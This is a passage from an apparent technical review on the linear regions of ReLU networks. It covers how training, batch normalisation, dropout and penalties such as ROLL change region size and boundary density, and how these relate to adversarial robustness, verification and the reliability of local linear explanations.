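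Counting regions exactly at so many points and times would take too long, so they used a proxy:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another, and move the input by 0.005 both ways along each. The resulting 50 points are the corners of a small polytope around the input.
2. Pass all the corners through the network.
3. Count the units whose pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others.

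They call this count local complexity and average it over many inputs.

If a unit's pre-activation has different signs at two corners of the polytope, its boundary must pass between them, so every unit the proxy counts is unstable. The proxy can miss a bent boundary that enters and leaves the polytope without separating any corners. The count is therefore a lower bound on the number of unstable units in the polytope, whereas Zhu and colleagues computed an upper bound for a ball.

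The polytope is also much thinner than a ball of the same radius, because it extends in only 25 of the 784 directions. For a randomly oriented boundary, the direction that points most nearly towards it typically has a component of 2.2/28 towards it. The polytope therefore reaches only boundaries within about 0.0004 of the image. This distance is close to the median region radius of 0.0006 in the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, if the pixel scales match.

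Humayun and colleagues checked the proxy against exact region counts from SplineCam at 20 points during the training of a three-layer MNIST network, using 500 training images and a radius of 0.001. Both counts fell, rose and fell again, though their values aren't directly comparable because SplineCam counts regions and the proxy counts units.

In most of their networks, local complexity went through the same phases:

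- It fell at the start. This phase depends on the initialisation and did not occur when they made the initial weights eight times as large.
- It then rose around both training and test images. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the rise was sharpest around the training images.
- Much later it fell again. In the four-layer network this began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs.

The second phase only partly fits Hanin and Rolnick's idea of memorisation. Local complexity generally kept rising until the network had fitted its training data, but in some of the MNIST networks accuracy had already peaked during the first fall in local complexity. In those networks, the extra boundaries near the training images were not needed to classify them correctly.

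During the final drop, the count also fell around random points, so the region boundaries had not simply moved from the data into empty space. SplineCam pictures of planes through three training images show the region boundaries concentrated near the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this process region migration.

They give exact counts for one network late in training, the one with enlarged initial weights. Two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and two squares of the same area away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. The squares near the boundary therefore had about 3.2 times as many regions per unit area. If the regions have similar shapes, a straight path there would cross about √3.2, or 1.8, times as many region boundaries per unit length. The regions away from the decision boundary are only moderately larger.

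Accuracy on adversarial images improved after the final fall. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the improvement began after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps the network was almost as accurate on adversarial images as on ordinary ones. Humayun and colleagues attribute the improvement to the migration. The timing supports a connection, but they did not move the boundaries while holding fixed everything else that training changes. They say they don't understand why migration starts so late.

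Their main experiments used networks without batch normalisation. When they trained a ResNet18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity around test images kept rising and they saw no migration. Ordinary image classifiers often use batch normalisation, so the region boundaries in those classifiers may never move away from the data in this way.

### A density defined with noise

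In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar look for a theoretical explanation of the late fall in local complexity, which they define differently, as a density of boundary area.

For fixed weights, an image almost never lies on a boundary, so a small enough ball around it contains no boundary. Patel and Montúfar therefore add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the boundaries at random. The boundary density at an input is the expected boundary area in a ball around it, divided by the ball's volume, as the ball shrinks to a point. Local complexity (LC) is the average of this density over the data.

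They derive the formula

LC = Σ over units i of E[ ‖∇zi(x)‖ pσ(zi(x)) ],

where pσ is the normal density with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average is over inputs and noise, and at each input the sum includes only units with an active path to the output. This is Hanin and Rolnick's product of gradient norm and bias density again, except that the weights now belong to one particular network and only the added noise is random.

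In terms of distance, a unit whose boundary is at d = |z| / ‖∇z‖ from the input contributes a normal density with standard deviation σ / ‖∇z‖, evaluated at d. The measure therefore mostly counts boundaries within about σ / ‖∇z‖ of the input, a range that differs from unit to unit.

As a result, local complexity in this sense can change even when no boundary moves. In the example network at (1, 0.8), z1 is 0.8 and its gradient has norm √2. If σ is 0.8 and only this unit receives noise, the unit contributes 0.43 to local complexity. Dividing its incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weight by ten changes neither the function nor any region, but the contribution drops to 0.07. This is because the noise is now large compared with the weights, so it usually moves the boundary far away. A drop in this measure may therefore reflect smaller weights rather than more distant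 boundaries.

### Low-rank features, gradients and weight decay

Patel and Montúfar's theorems bound local complexity using gradient norms. Since pσ is never larger than 0.4/σ, local complexity is at most 0.4/σ times the sum of the units' average gradient norms, so anything that keeps these gradients small limits local complexity.

One such limit comes from the rank of the network's features. The gradients of all units in a layer form the rows of a matrix, the layer's Jacobian, and its rank is the number of independent input directions to which the layer responds. If layer l has n_l units and an average rank of R_l, and no Jacobian has a singular value above s, then

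LC ≤ (0.4/σ) s Σ over layers l of √(n_l R_l).

A fall in rank from 100 to 4 in every layer lowers this limit fivefold. (The published bound has the number of input features in place of √n_l. That can be too small when a very wide layer has few inputs.)

Patel and Montúfar tested the connection between local complexity and rank on artificial data with 100 input features, using a network with four layers of 200 units. Across six runs, the correlation was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. On other datasets, the rank changed in more complicated ways during training.

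They also relate local complexity to what they call total variation, the average norm of the output's gradient over the data. Apart from some correction terms, total variation is at most local complexity multiplied by a factor that depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a change. If that factor stays moderate, a network with low local complexity is nearly flat around typical inputs, which makes adversarial examples harder to find by following the gradient.

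In a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity and total variation fell late in training as adversarial accuracy rose. The relationship was clearest when the initial weights were twice the usual size. An exact explanation in such a network would have small coefficients, whether or not it held over a larger region.

A unit's gradient cannot exceed the product of the norms of the weight matrices before it, so weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, lowers this limit. Patel and Montúfar bound local complexity by a power of the overall size of the weights. In an informal corollary, they bound local complexity late in training by a multiple of log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay.

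They explain the timing with a theory that divides training into an early phase, when the weights stay near their initial values, and a later phase, when weight decay moves them towards a small-norm solution. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that local complexity changes little as long as the weights change little. They apply the rest of the theory only as a heuristic, because the underlying theorem requires smooth networks.

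Weight decay cannot fully explain the late fall in local complexity, since Humayun and colleagues observed it in convolutional networks trained without weight decay. The bounds also put an upper limit on local complexity but do not show that training lowers it, and Patel and Montúfar leave how it changes during training as an open problem.

### Paths within and between classes

Özkan and Hirsch counted gate flips on straight segments between cases in the breast-cancer data, before and after training. They divided the 569 cases into training and test sets in ten ways and trained five networks of each architecture on each division, giving 50 runs per architecture. Each run had 300 steps, each using all the training cases. The segments joined test cases and stayed the same during training, so any change in the count comes from the network alone. As a control, they also counted flips on segments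 between random points with the same spread in each feature as the data.

The table gives the average change in the number of flips. The last three columns divide the result for the three-layer network by layer.

| Segment | Two layers of 64 | Three layers of 64 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant to malignant | −24.1% | −27.3% | −7.7% | −27.1% | −48.5% |
| Benign to benign | −22.5% | −25.9% | −7.6% | −26.1% | −45.1% |
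| Malignant to benign | +18.6% | +15.5% | +7.6% | +10.1% | +30.5% |
| Random to random | −4.3% | −9.2% | 0.0% | −10.4% | −17.7% |

For each of the three kinds of segment between real cases, the total number of flips changed in the same direction in all 50 runs of both architectures. In the two-layer network, the total fell from about 46 to about 35 on a segment between two malignant cases, and rose from about 71 to about 84 on a segment between a malignant and a benign case.

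The first and third rows show that training redistributes boundaries instead of adding or removing them everywhere. In the first layer, it probably does this by rotating hyperplanes. A hyperplane that passes near the origin separates two random points about half the time, whatever its orientation, which would explain why the control did not change there. Rotating the hyperplane to separate malignant from benign cases makes it less likely to fall between two cases of the same class.

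The boundaries of units in deeper layers can also bend, so they have more freedom to avoid one class and gather between the two. Humayun and colleagues likewise found that these units contributed more to the concentration around the decision boundary.

The changes developed steadily and had nearly levelled off after 150 to 300 steps. The pattern persisted in runs of 1,000 steps and with biases of different sizes. These results come from a single, fairly easy dataset on which the networks were 97% accurate. The counts cover whole segments, so they don't measure how far the nearest boundary is from the cases at either end.

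### When the labels are too hard to fit

In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how task difficulty affects the number of regions. They trained a network with three layers of 32 units on random points in a square, each with a random label, so the network could only memorise them. They then counted the regions in the square exactly. Qi and Wei (2023) had reported similar counts from an earlier version of the same experiment in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*.

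| Training points | Before training | Epoch 10 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 938 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 949 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,030 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 824 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 796 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 838 | 44 | 41 |

After ten epochs the count had dropped in every row, as in the early phase that Hanin and Rolnick observed. It then rose well above its initial value when there were at most 1,000 points, but fell sharply when there were 5,000 or 10,000. The rise supports the idea that memorising examples takes extra regions.

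The collapse probably happens because the network fails to learn. It has about 2,300 weights and biases, too few to memorise 10,000 random labels, and decision maps for this case show no effective boundary between the classes. A network that can do little better than give both labels equal probability everywhere needs few regions, so regions can be large even when the predictions are useless.

Qi and colleagues averaged each region count over five runs, but the counts before training were almost identical, so the runs apparently shared their initial weights. If so, the counts may vary more between independently initialised networks than reported. The collapse also depended on the training method. With plain gradient descent and 5,000 points, 962 regions remained after 10,000 epochs, only 16% fewer than at the start.

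With three inputs, the same architecture started with about 12,660 regions. After 100 epochs of training, it had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. The effect of difficulty was similar but weaker. Humayun and colleagues, who gave random labels to MNIST images, found that more images prolonged the rise in local complexity and delayed the final fall. Their networks may have been large enough to keep memorising in cases where the small ones stopped.

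### How far the findings agree

| Study | Training | Where | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanin and Rolnick | 20 epochs | Around images and noise | Distance to nearest boundary | Rises, then falls |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20 epochs | Around images and noise | Upper bound on regions | Falls, then rises |
| Humayun and colleagues | Up to 20,000 epochs on MNIST | Around images and random points | Units that switch in a small polytope | Falls, rises, falls |
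| Özkan and Hirsch | 300 steps | Between cases | Exact number of flips | Falls within classes, rises between them |
| Qi and colleagues | Up to 50,000 epochs | Whole square | Exact number of regions | Falls, then rises or collapses |

The first three rows are consistent once the length of training is taken into account. A greater distance means fewer boundaries nearby, so Hanin and Rolnick, and Zhu and colleagues, saw the number of nearby boundaries fall and then rise, as it does at the start of Humayun and colleagues' curves, but they stopped training before the final fall. Epochs are an imperfect measure of training length here, because an epoch of 60,000 images has many more steps than an epoch of 1,000. But with batches of 128 images, 20 epochs of the full MNIST training set are about 9,400 steps, slightly fewer than the number at which the final fall began.

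Özkan and Hirsch's result doesn't require long training. Their runs took no more steps than the early phase of the other experiments, when boundaries near the data become sparser. They saw no later rise in boundary density on segments within a class, perhaps because the task was easy enough to need little memorisation.

Their experiment shows that the measured change depends on where one looks. Boundaries became rarer within classes and more common between them, so an average over all segments would have hidden much of the change. An infinite line crosses each first-layer boundary once wherever training moves it, so Hanin and Rolnick's counts along such lines could reveal even less of this shift. Comparing data with random points is not enough either, since Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity fell around both. The contrast appears between places near the decision boundary and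 places far from it.

The choice of measure matters most for the region radius. If boundaries were scattered independently, halving their density would double the mean radius, but training may not thin them evenly. In the shallowest MNIST network of Humayun and colleagues, the final fall appeared with larger polytopes but not with smaller ones. Evidently, some boundaries stayed close to the training images while others moved away. None of these researchers computed exact radii after such long training, so how much the radius grows is uncertain.

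The available figures suggest that training has a modest effect on the size of regions near the data in networks that learn their task. Hanin and Rolnick's values stay between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, less than a factor of four, across all their networks and the whole of training. A 24% drop in flips makes the average gap between boundaries on a segment 1.3 times as long, and the squares near and far from the decision boundary differ by a factor of about 1.8 per unit length. By comparison, the median radius on MNIST would have to grow by a factor of 180 to match a change of one grey level in every pixel.

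## Experiments that change training to enlarge or shrink regions

Training can move region boundaries much further from the data than usual. On MNIST, a penalty on nearby boundaries has produced networks with an average region radius of about 0.2, roughly 200 times the usual value for networks of that size, with almost no loss of accuracy. A radius of 0.2 is about twice the size of a one-grey-level change in every pixel. On harder images, the same penalty reduced accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Some common techniques, such as batch normalisation, make regions smaller.

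### A penalty on nearby boundaries

Croce and colleagues wanted to train networks whose resistance to adversarial perturbations they could prove. For each training input, they added this penalty to the usual loss:

max(0, 1 − r/R) + max(0, 1 − d/D).

Here r is the region radius, and d is the distance to the decision boundary, calculated from the affine function at the input. If the network misclassifies the input, d is negative. R and D are the targets for r and d. Each part of the penalty shrinks as its distance grows and reaches zero at the target.

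In the example network at (1, 0.8), r is 0.379, and d is 0.274 if a positive output is correct. With both targets at 0.5, the penalty is 0.24 + 0.45 = 0.69.

Pushing away only the nearest boundary could leave the next one almost as close, so Croce and colleagues averaged the first part over many boundaries. They started with the nearest 10% of all units and narrowed this to 2% by the end of training.

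### Why a large region gives an exact certificate

Finding the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction is NP-hard in general. But when d is no larger than r, as in the example network, d is exactly the size of that perturbation.

The nearest point of the calculated decision boundary then lies inside the region, so the prediction does change there. No smaller perturbation can change it, because the same affine function applies everywhere within distance d.

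In ordinary networks r is usually far smaller than d, so this shortcut rarely applies. The table shows how often it applied to test images in fully connected networks with 1,024 hidden units.

| Data | Hidden layers | Error, ordinary | Error, penalised | Exact distance known, ordinary | Exact distance known, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | 10 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
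| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 9.6% | 10.2% | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 10.5% | 11.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 12.3% | 11.2% | 1.1% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 11.3% | 12.8% | 0.1% | 94.9% |

In convolutional networks the share stayed below 0.1% even with the penalty.

The exact distances can also be used to check how well attacks work. For 18.5% of the traffic-sign test images, the smallest perturbation the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack found was at least 10% larger than necessary. Robustness estimates based on such attacks can therefore be too optimistic for individual images.

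### How far the boundaries moved

The shares for MNIST are low because its decision boundaries are far from the images, and even a greatly enlarged region usually ends before reaching one.

Croce and colleagues report the average distance within which their method guarantees the prediction, which is the smaller of r and d. It is 0.22 for the MNIST network with one hidden layer and 0.31 for the one with ten. Since r is the smaller of the two for at least 99.8% of images, these averages are close to the mean region radius. (They count only valid pixel values, which raises such distances by about 20% on average.)

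For a network with 1,024 units, Hanin and Rolnick's range of 0.4/N to 1.5/N gives a mean radius between 0.0004 and 0.0015. The penalty therefore seems to have enlarged the radius at least 150-fold. This estimate is indirect because Croce and colleagues did not list radii for their ordinary networks.

A radius of 0.22 is large enough to matter in practice. Changing every pixel by two grey levels moves an image about this far, so no such change could flip a gate at an image with that radius. Noise of 1% of full brightness would almost never flip one either, because it moves the image only about 0.01 towards any given boundary.

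The region may have many boundaries just beyond this distance. Croce and colleagues extended the method to continue through up to five neighbouring regions, each time replacing the distance to one boundary with the distance to the next. The average guarantee for the one-layer network rose only from 0.22 to 0.29. If boundaries were scattered independently, the sixth would on average be six times as far away as the nearest. The penalty apparently keeps boundaries away from each image but leaves many just beyond the gap, as expected if it stops applying once boundaries reach a target distance.

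### What the penalty cost and what it bought

Accuracy fell more for convolutional networks, which Croce and colleagues trained to withstand a limited change in every pixel. The last two columns give the error when an attacker chooses the change.

| Data | Budget per pixel | Error, ordinary | Error, penalised | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 grey levels | 0.9% | 1.7% | at least 74% | 6% |
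| Traffic signs | 4 grey levels | 7.1% | 13.3% | at least 63% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 grey levels | 24.6% | 34.6% | at least 91% | 58–61% |

The penalty also made the networks much easier to verify, since fewer units can switch within the budget. An exact verifier ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images for an ordinary MNIST network and proved almost nothing. On the penalised networks, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

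To isolate the effect of larger regions, Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the part of the penalty that concerns the decision boundary. In the ten-layer Fashion-MNIST network, dropping the region part reduced the average distance guaranteed by a separate verification method from 0.68 to 0.13. The perturbation size needed by the Carlini–Wagner attack hardly changed, at 1.18 with the region part and 1.15 without it. Larger regions therefore made this network's robustness easier to prove but did not noticeably increase it. In the ten-layer traffic-sign network, including the region part did make attacks harder, raising the average perturbation needed from 0.48 to 0.67.

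### From the region radius to the ROLL loss

Lee and colleagues enlarged regions for a different purpose, to keep the gradient stable around each input. They call their training loss ROLL, for robust local linearity, and derive it in five steps:

1. Subtract a multiple of the region radius, min |z|/‖∇z‖, from the training loss. This objective is hard to optimise, because only the nearest unit counts at any moment and dividing by a gradient norm makes the loss change abruptly.
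2. Require |z| ≥ 1 for every unit at every training input. This excludes nothing useful. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by its smallest |z| on the training data, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number, meets the requirement without moving any boundary. (It fails only if a training input lies exactly on a boundary.)
3. Replace |z| in the radius with 1. The result, 1/‖∇z‖, is never larger than the true distance, so increasing it raises a lower bound on the radius.
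4. Minimise ‖∇z‖² instead of maximising 1/‖∇z‖, and replace the strict requirement with the penalty C max(0, 1 − |z|), where C is a constant.
5. Average over many units instead of taking only the worst one.

The added term is then a multiple of the average, over the chosen units, of

‖∇z‖² + C max(0, 1 − |z|).

This resembles the loss of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Here, though, the inputs have no labels, so each unit only has to keep its boundary away from the training inputs, whichever side they lie on.

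With C = 1, the three units of the example network contribute 2.2, 2.3 and 10 at (1, 0.8). z3 contributes the most and also has the nearest boundary. But unlike the radius, the new term depends on the scale of the weights. Rescaling z3 as in step 2, but by a factor of ten, cuts its contribution from 10 to 0.98 without moving its boundary. The ROLL loss can therefore fall without the region growing, so the radii have to be measured.

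### The radii that ROLL produced

For MNIST, Lee and colleagues searched over the penalty strength, the constant C and the share of units included. They selected the network with the largest median radius on validation data among those as accurate as the ordinary network, and used the same criterion to select another with accuracy one percentage point lower.

| Training | Test accuracy | Median 2-norm radius | Median 1-norm radius | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
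|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.0530 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.1593 | 8,523 |

At equal accuracy, the median 2-norm radius grew about 15-fold, and giving up one percentage point of accuracy increased it by a further factor of three. Changing every pixel by one grey level still moves an image 12 times the median radius in the first ROLL network and almost 4 times the median radius in the second. In the second network, the typical rounding error of an 8-bit image (0.032) is about as large as the median radius.

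The improvement is large enough to be useful when only one pixel changes. For half of the test images, any one pixel can change by at least 13 grey levels in the first ROLL network, or 40 in the second, before a gate flips, compared with 1.3 in the ordinary network.

For an image with the median radius, the probability that random noise of 1% of full brightness carries it across its nearest boundary also falls, from 48% to 18% in the first ROLL network and to 0.15% in the second. The probability that at least one gate flips is higher, because other boundaries may be only slightly further away.

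The regions also began to include more than one test image. In the 98% network, all images in a shared region had the same label. In the 97% network, some regions contained visually similar digits with different labels, such as 1 and 7. The exact explanation has the same coefficients for both digits in such a region. The network can still classify them differently, because one affine function can give them different scores, but the coefficients no longer reflect anything specific to either image.

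ROLL had a similar effect on the recurrent network that identifies speakers. The median 2-norm radius rose from 0.000061 to 0.000207 at equal accuracy, and to 0.00125 with accuracy one percentage point lower. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, since Lee and colleagues had no validation data for this task and chose the settings using the test set.

The full ROLL loss made each MNIST training step about 20 times slower. Estimating the gradient norms from three randomly chosen pixels reduced the step time to a little over twice that of ordinary training, with comparable accuracy and radii. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to train their residual network on Caltech-256 photographs without losing accuracy.

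The ROLL radii on MNIST are much smaller than the averages of 0.22 and 0.31 that Croce and colleagues obtained. The reason is uncertain because nobody seems to have compared the methods on the same network. Croce and colleagues penalised the distances themselves, concentrated on the nearest boundaries, and trained for 100 epochs. The selected ROLL networks were trained for 20 epochs with a penalty that covered all units and that smaller weights can satisfy.

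### Seeking near-linearity instead of fewer boundaries

A user who can tolerate a small error may not need to remove boundaries at all. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, train a network so that its loss changes almost linearly throughout a ball around each input. If ℓ is the loss at input x, and δ is a perturbation within a budget ε, their measure of nonlinearity is

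max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" trains a network to keep its loss ℓ close to linear within a small ball around each training input x. The method uses a few gradient steps to search for the perturbation δ at which the loss differs most from its linear approximation at x. It then penalises both this error and the size of the linear change δ·∇ℓ(x). The two penalties limit how much the loss can rise within the ball. On ImageNet, the network kept 47% accuracy under strong attacks of up to four grey levels per pixel.

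This measure is largely independent of the number of boundaries. Crossing the boundary of a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.99 for negative values changes the unit's slope by only 1%, so a network can be nearly linear within a ball that contains thousands of such boundaries. The measure can also be nonzero inside a single region, because the usual classification loss is curved even where the class scores are affine.

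Penalties of this kind also work for networks with smooth activations. Zhang and Wu suggest using such a measure to define "soft" linear regions for those networks. These soft regions need not be convex, so the methods for computing exact radii and margins would not apply.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation was designed to make training easier, but it also determines where boundaries lie. During training, it subtracts the mean m of a unit's pre-activation over the current batch of inputs and divides by the standard deviation s. It then multiplies by a learned scale a and adds a learned shift c. The unit switches where

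a(z − m)/s + c = 0, that is, where z = m − sc/a.

The boundary is therefore |c/a| standard deviations from the batch mean, whatever the unit's original bias. Training starts with c = 0, so every first-layer boundary initially passes through the batch's average input. Without batch normalisation, a bias can place the boundary anywhere, including far outside the data.

A rough calculation shows why this should also bring boundaries closer to individual inputs. If a unit's pre-activations are normally distributed over the data, the share of inputs within a given short distance of the boundary is largest when the boundary passes through the mean. Moving the boundary two standard deviations away reduces that share to about a seventh.

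In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained matched networks with and without batch normalisation on three artificial datasets with two input features. They then counted every region in a square around the average input.

| Hidden layers | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation | Ratio |
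|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 128 units | 29,351 | 161,100 | 5.5 |
| Three of 64 units | 5,868 | 30,434 | 5.2 |
| Five of 32 units | 2,617 | 38,255 | 14.6 |

If the regions have similar shapes, a straight path crosses 2.3 to 3.8 times as many boundaries in the normalised networks. In networks with a single hidden layer, the counts rose by factors of 1.5 to 3.4. At least 80% of that increase came from boundaries crossing one another inside the square, and the rest came from extra boundaries entering it.

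Counting regions was impractical for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so Qi and colleagues measured how far each unit's boundary was from the average of the data in its layer. The boundaries were generally closer with batch normalisation, in all three hidden layers and on all three datasets. The average is not a real input, so these distances do not directly give the radius around one. Qi and colleagues also do not prove that batch normalisation must increase the number of regions after training. Their comparison depends on two assumptions about where trained boundaries lie, which the experiments support.

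Zhang and Wu measured regions that contain real test images. In their MNIST networks, which had test accuracies between 97.5% and 98.3%, batch normalisation made the regions shorter as well as narrower. The regions extended a distance of 12 to 13 from a test image in ordinary networks, compared with 7.5 in batch-normalised networks trained at the higher of two learning rates and 3.8 at the lower.

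Batch normalisation is affine after training, so a network without it could represent the same function with the same regions. The difference arises because training with batch normalisation finds different weights.

### Dropout and learning rate

In Zhang and Wu's MNIST networks, dropout instead narrowed the regions near the decision boundary between a test image and the average image of another class. The regions around test images remained about as long as in ordinary networks. They rarely contained a decision boundary, and included inputs from an average of only 1.01 to 1.05 of the ten classes.

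Dropout also made the boundaries more nearly parallel to one another, whereas batch normalisation made them more nearly perpendicular. In two-dimensional slices, many of the dropout network's boundaries ran close to the decision boundary in similar directions. Humayun and colleagues saw a similar concentration after very long training, but these networks were trained with early stopping.

A higher learning rate also made the widths of the regions more variable, except with batch normalisation, where the widths depended less on the rate. A lower rate usually left more regions close to each test image. Two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can therefore have quite different regions because of their learning rates, which users of an explanation seldom see.

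### Pulling boundaries towards the data

Some researchers train networks to have smaller regions, because more regions near the data let a network fit more detailed functions. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, penalize large pre-activations. For each layer, they take the 2-norm of all its pre-activations at an input, divide by the number of pre-activations, and average over the batch. The penalty is strongest early in training and then fades.

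The reasoning uses the same distance formula as ROLL. Reducing |z| while the gradient stays the same brings a unit's boundary closer to the input. Wei and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, each additional boundary that crosses a neighbourhood of an input adds at least one region there. But a network can also reduce its pre-activations by shrinking its weights, which may not move any boundaries.

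They therefore counted regions exactly, in small networks trained on 500 random points in a square. The penalty increased the number of regions in an ordinary network and in one with residual connections, with and without batch normalisation. It also sped up early training and raised test accuracy for most of the run.

On ImageNet, the penalty improved early accuracy in ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and a vision transformer. Final accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. These networks have too many regions to count, so it is unclear whether the penalty made them smaller. The vision transformer improved in the same way even though it has smooth activations and no exact regions, which suggests the benefit may have another cause.

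ROLL pushes pre-activations away from zero, while region seeding pulls them towards zero. Both can leave final accuracy almost unchanged, so good accuracy evidently does not require regions of a particular size.

### The training objective

The task a network learns can also affect its regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl trained the same small encoder with seven objectives and counted the regions in a plane through three images. Some objectives used class labels, while others were self-supervised, so the network learned from unlabelled images. One self-supervised objective, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for copies of different images.

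On MNIST, the ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy, while SimCLR had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. SupCon, a similar method that uses labels, offers a fairer comparison. When its accuracy reached 83.7% during training, it had 7,200 regions. That is 1.7 times SimCLR's count, compared with 3 times for the ordinary classifier, so a straight path would cross only about 1.3 times as many boundaries in SupCon as in SimCLR.

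In one comparison on Fashion-MNIST, the network with fewer regions was more accurate. A network trained with triplet loss, which uses labels to bring images of the same class together, had 41,413 regions and 82.0% accuracy, while the ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1% accuracy.

These networks differed in weight decay and learning rate as well as in objective. Muthivhi and van Zyl trained the classifier without weight decay and all the others with it. Weight decay may itself reduce the density of boundaries near the data, so it could explain part of the gap between the classifier and the rest. SupCon and SimCLR used the same weight decay and learning rate, so neither setting can explain the gap between them.

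They also deliberately made one self-supervised method fail by removing a component that normally prevents the network from giving every image nearly the same output. Within about 150 training steps, the number of regions fell to about 5% of its initial value. The remaining regions were very large, but the network no longer distinguished between images.

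## How the affine map changes beyond the region's boundary

A small region seriously limits an explanation only if the affine function changes much at the region's edge. The network's output is continuous across the boundary, and one ReLU switching on or off usually changes the coefficients only slightly. In small networks trained on MNIST, the regions around an image have similar gradients, so an explanation can stay roughly right far beyond the region radius. In deep networks for photographs, the small changes add up faster, and changing each pixel by eight grey levels can produce a very different explanation for the same predicted class.

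### What one gate flip does

Take one unit with pre-activation z and hold all other gates fixed. The output then depends on the unit only through ReLU(z):

f(x) = A(x) + s ReLU(z(x)).

Here A is an affine function that collects the contributions of all paths that avoid the unit, and s is the unit's downstream sensitivity, the amount by which the network's output rises when the unit's output rises by one.

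The gradient of f is ∇A while the unit is off, and turning the unit on adds s∇z to it. The affine functions on the two sides of the boundary differ by s z(x) at any input x. Since z is zero on the boundary, they agree there and f is continuous.

*On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (Kim and Kim, 2018) proves that neighbouring regions differ in exactly one gate, apart from degenerate cases, so holding the other gates fixed is justified.

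In the example network, the output has gradient (3, 9) at (1, 0.8). The table shows what happens when each of the three gates turns off.

| Gate | Downstream sensitivity | Unit's gradient | New gradient of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 6 | (1, 1) | (−3, 3) |
| z2 | −3 | (1, −1) | (6, 6) |
| z3 | 3 | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |

In a network with very few units, one unit switching on or off can reverse the sign of a coefficient in the affine map or make every coefficient zero. In a large network, each unit usually carries a small part of the signal, so the map changes little.

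The gradient changes only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so the output's sensitivity to any move parallel to the boundary stays the same. In a classifier, s has a different value for each class, and the flip adds a rank-one matrix to W.

Almost every gate flip changes the function at least a little. In their breast-cancer networks, Özkan and Hirsch compared the number of gate flips on a segment with the number of points where the output's slope changed. The two were equal in 159,094 of 159,100 measurements. In the other six, a flip changed the slope by about one part in a billion, too little for their test to detect. Counting regions treats such a flip the same as one that reverses a coefficient's sign.

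### The error along a line

Suppose the input moves in a direction v of length one and meets boundaries at distances t1, t2 and so on. At each crossing the output's slope along the line jumps by

J = s |∇z·v|,

with s and ∇z taken at that crossing. The absolute value appears because a ReLU always bends upwards. A unit that turns on adds a rising contribution, and a unit that turns off removes a falling one, so the sign of the jump is the sign of s in both cases.

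After a jump, the output drifts away from the old prediction in proportion to the distance travelled since the crossing. The linearisation error, which is the network's output minus the output predicted by the original affine function, is therefore

E(t) = Σ Jk (t − tk),

summed over all crossings before t.

An input moving from (1, 0.8) in the direction (0, −1) reaches the boundary of z3 at a distance of 0.4. At this boundary, s and |∇z3·v| are both 3, so the slope increases by 9, from −9 to 0. At a distance of 0.5, the input is 0.1 past the boundary, and the formula gives an error of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the original affine function gave −1.9 and the network gave −1.

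A path along (−1, 0) crosses two boundaries. Gate z2 turns off at a distance of 0.7, which changes the slope along the path by −3, and z1 turns off at 0.8, which changes it by 6. At a distance of 0.9, where the input is (0.1, 0.8), the error is −3 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.1 = 0, so the original formula correctly gives −0.1. But the gradient there is (0, 0) instead of (3, 9). An explanation from the original region can predict the output correctly at a new input while giving the wrong sensitivities.

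### When jumps cancel and when they add up

If all downstream sensitivities are positive, every crossing adds to the error. This happens in a network with one hidden layer and only positive output weights, whose output is convex. In most networks the sensitivities have both signs, so the jumps partly cancel.

Suppose K jumps of equal size J are evenly spaced along a path of length t. The error is about KJt/2 if the jumps all have the same sign, and typically about Jt√(K/3) if their signs are random and independent. For K = 100, these errors are about 50Jt and 5.8Jt.

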